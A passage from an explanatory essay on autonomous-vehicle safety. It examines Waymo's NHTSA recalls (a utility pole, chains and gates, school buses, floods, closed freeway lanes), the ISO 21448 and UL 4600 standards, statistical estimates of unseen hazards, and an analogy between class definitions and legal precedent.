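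The groups have unclear edges, as expected. As printed, μ never falls to 0, yet by the paper's definition a group includes every condition with μ above 0, so each group would contain all conditions. The program evidently uses a narrower test to assign new observations to groups.

Salvi and colleagues report that, on the dataset they used, their monitor improved safety more than existing monitors did without making the system unavailable too often. It would be little help with the walking robot, though, because the component usually works on a clear day in a city street, and the monitor has no information about the object itself. It is better suited to deciding where and when the fleet should drive.

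### A utility pole and a chain across the road

Manufacturers in the United States must file a report with the regulator NHTSA when they recall vehicles for a safety defect, and Waymo has filed several about its driving software. These reports are some of the best public records of how a developer responds to cases its system handled badly. The table lists six recalls. The last row is based on *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

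| Report | What the vehicles did | Vehicles | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Hit a wooden utility pole | 672 | Software and maps |
| May 2025 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | Software |
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software |
| May 2026 | Drove into a flooded stretch of road | 3,791 | Where and when the cars drive, until a final remedy is ready |
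| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software and operating procedures |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, until a remedy is ready |

The rising numbers mostly reflect the growth of the fleet. Vehicles that run the same software share its faults, so the number recalled is a poor measure of how serious a fault was.

In the first case, a car with no passengers hit the pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions under which this could happen: the pole stood within the road, with no hard road edge on the map between it and the drivable surface; the perception system had given it a "low damage score"; it was in the car's intended path; and there was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

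The software must have detected the pole, since it gave the pole a score. That score is presumably an estimate of the harm that hitting the object would do, which a car needs in some form to treat a carrier bag differently from a brick. If so, the main fault was that the software classified a solid pole as something it could hit without much harm. The software also seems to have relied on mapped road edges to keep the car away from poles, and the map had none for this alley. Waymo changed how the software responds to "pole or pole-like permanent objects" and added the missing edges, and the whole fleet had both changes 16 days after the collision. Utility poles are among the most familiar street objects, so this was an oversight and not a case of open texture.

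The barriers took much longer to fix. NHTSA cited seven collisions with chains or gates between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo reported nine more to the agency, the last in December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the system detected the barriers "or" how it responded to them. A chain is thin and a gate is mostly gaps, so the software may have classified the space as free. Or it may have detected the chain but rated the likely damage from hitting it as low, as it did with the pole. These faults need different remedies, and the report does not show which one Waymo fixed.

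Waymo says its engineers had identified such barriers as an area for improvement before the regulator asked about them. The new software reached the whole fleet just over two years after the first collision. The report calls the objects "chains, gates, and other gate-like roadway barriers". That description is sensible for a regulator, but a tester would still have to decide whether it covers a rope with flags on it or a row of bollards.

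### Floods and closed lanes in 2026

In April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) explains that the car detected the water, recognised that it might be impassable, and drove in at reduced speed. The fault was therefore in how the car responded to the water. On the same day, Waymo barred its cars from higher-speed roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. This applied the second step of the procedure to a whole fleet, and Waymo could do it without first deciding how deep a puddle has to be to count as a flood.

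Construction zones have been harder. In six events in Phoenix that April, cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given more weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo suspended freeway driving and then released software that recognises the zones better and gives them higher priority. It also slows the car when it may be in a construction zone, which is a good way to handle doubt about what is on the road or about what counts as a construction zone.

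Freeway driving resumed on 25 June. Rivers reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. At about the same time, another car tried to overtake police who were slowing all traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

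A rolling roadblock closes a lane without cones, signs or workers, so a car that looked only for construction zones would not recognise it. The earlier fix was meant to keep cars out of lanes that someone has closed, and that purpose covers rolling roadblocks. However, Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* describes several of the later incidents as occurring in ordinary construction zones, so an overly narrow class cannot fully explain the incidents.

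A second recall at the same time concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The car had evidently recognised the officer, but it may have had no rule for how long an instruction stays in force once the officer is out of sight.

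### When a change disturbs an older decision

The school bus recall shows why the procedure needs its fifth step. Waymo's software had a rule against holding up priority vehicles such as buses, and another that required stopping for school buses with flashing red lights, as the law does. The two rules worked together until a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. The release didn't change either rule or the definition of a school bus. But according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus could then classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the lights were still flashing.

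Waymo received 12 citations for this behaviour and corrected the software by 17 November 2025, with no collisions. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the correction. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has had no citations since March 2026. The inquiry is meant to determine whether the later incidents had other causes.

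A developer who checks only the labels would miss a fault like this, since the car classified the bus correctly throughout. She has to test what the car does for each decision, and repeat all of these tests after every release, even one that seems unrelated. Retraining can do similar damage, as it did to one of the models in *CoLT-Drive*.

### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448 requires developers to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. In the process Borg and colleagues outline, developers first test the system on the known scenarios and modify it if the remaining risk is too high. They then search for unknown ones, for instance by driving or simulating a wide range of situations. Any they find become known scenarios and go back through the process. Finally, they estimate how likely the vehicle is to encounter hazardous scenarios they still have not found,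 and accept the system only if that risk is small enough.

The standard allows some cases to remain unknown but requires an argument that they are rare or mild enough, so the definition does not have to cover everything. The walking robot would start as an unknown scenario, but once it is known, the developer still has to choose its class.

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, puts more weight on what happens after release. Developers attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the claims in their safety case, and keep measuring in the field. If a result contradicts a claim, they have to revise the system or the argument. For the claim that the car always gives unclassified objects enough room, an indicator could be the number of times it passed one at less than a metre. Developers can use this count to find a bad assumption before anyone is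 hurt.

### Estimating the surprises still to come

The final estimate in ISO 21448 concerns things that nobody has found yet, and statisticians have methods for this. Borg and colleagues used one of them, capture–recapture, after several reviewers had inspected a document independently, to estimate how much work remained. In its simplest form, if one reviewer finds *a* problems, another finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, the total is about

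*N* = *ab* / *c*

If one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The reviewers have found 25 different problems, so about five remain. The method assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all the problems are equally easy to find. If two engineers both fail to imagine a walking robot, neither will list it, and their close agreement on everything else will make the estimate of remaining problems reassuringly low.

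For a fleet on the road, another estimate, known as Good–Turing, is more useful. Suppose engineers log 500 encounters with unfamiliar objects and sort them into kinds, and 30 of the kinds have turned up only once. The probability that the next unfamiliar object belongs to a kind they have not yet seen is then about

30 / 500 = 0.06

so among the next 50 unfamiliar objects, roughly three would be of new kinds. If this figure falls from month to month, the developer has some evidence that her list is catching up with the streets where the cars drive.

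The estimate assumes that the future resembles the past, so it doesn't account for a courier firm that buys a thousand robots next spring, or a move to another city. It includes only the surprises that somebody noticed, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen kinds are.

The encounters also need to be independent. The seven cars that drove between the cones all did so on the same day, 18 May, and were running the same software, so they should count as closer to one encounter than to seven.

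The count also depends on how the engineers sort objects into kinds, which brings back the problem of definition. If a chain, a swing gate and a lifting barrier each appeared once, they account for three of the 30. If the engineers group them as "gate-like barriers", they become one kind seen three times, and the estimate falls to 0.054. With a few dozen such choices, two careful teams could reach quite different figures from the same log.

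### Recorded decisions as precedents

Judges in common-law countries have long revised vague rules one case at a time. A court decides a dispute and publishes the facts and its reasons, and later courts follow the decision when the relevant facts are alike. If a new case differs in a way that matters to those reasons, a court can decide it differently.

A developer could keep a similar record. Her entry for the walking robot might read:

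- **Facts:** a machine on two legs, at walking pace, with nobody on board.
- **Decision:** not a pedestrian. The planner predicts its movement as it would a pedestrian's, but does not brake so hard for it that people might be hurt.
- **Reasons:** it moves and stumbles like a person on foot, but it cannot be injured.

When a four-legged delivery robot appears, the same reasons apply, so the decision should be the same even though the recorded facts mention two legs. If a child climbs onto one of these robots, the reason about injury no longer applies, and the developer must protect the child. A rule that mentioned only two-legged machines would have missed the first case and given the wrong answer in the second if the child's robot had two legs. The reasons also help later developers, who would otherwise find a label with no explanation.

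Retraining a detector differs from following a legal precedent in two ways. A judge can read the reasons in a precedent and apply them, but a conventional detector receives the decision only as labels. After retraining, it may extend the decision to things nobody intended, such as people in bulky costumes. Retraining it on images of robots might also change how it classifies wheelchair users, while a ruling about robots is unlikely to change a judge's mind about wheelchair users.

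Courts are also supposed to be independent of the parties, whereas the developer rules on her own product and has a commercial interest in the vehicle stopping less often. Nobody argues the other side, and she usually doesn't have to publish her reasons. A regulator can provide some outside scrutiny, as NHTSA did when it asked whether the school bus correction had worked, but it tends to step in after a series of incidents and rarely sees the decision about how to define the class.

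A court can leave a question open until someone brings a case that raises it, but a self-driving car that meets a robot with a child on its back has to respond before anyone can decide whether an earlier ruling applies.
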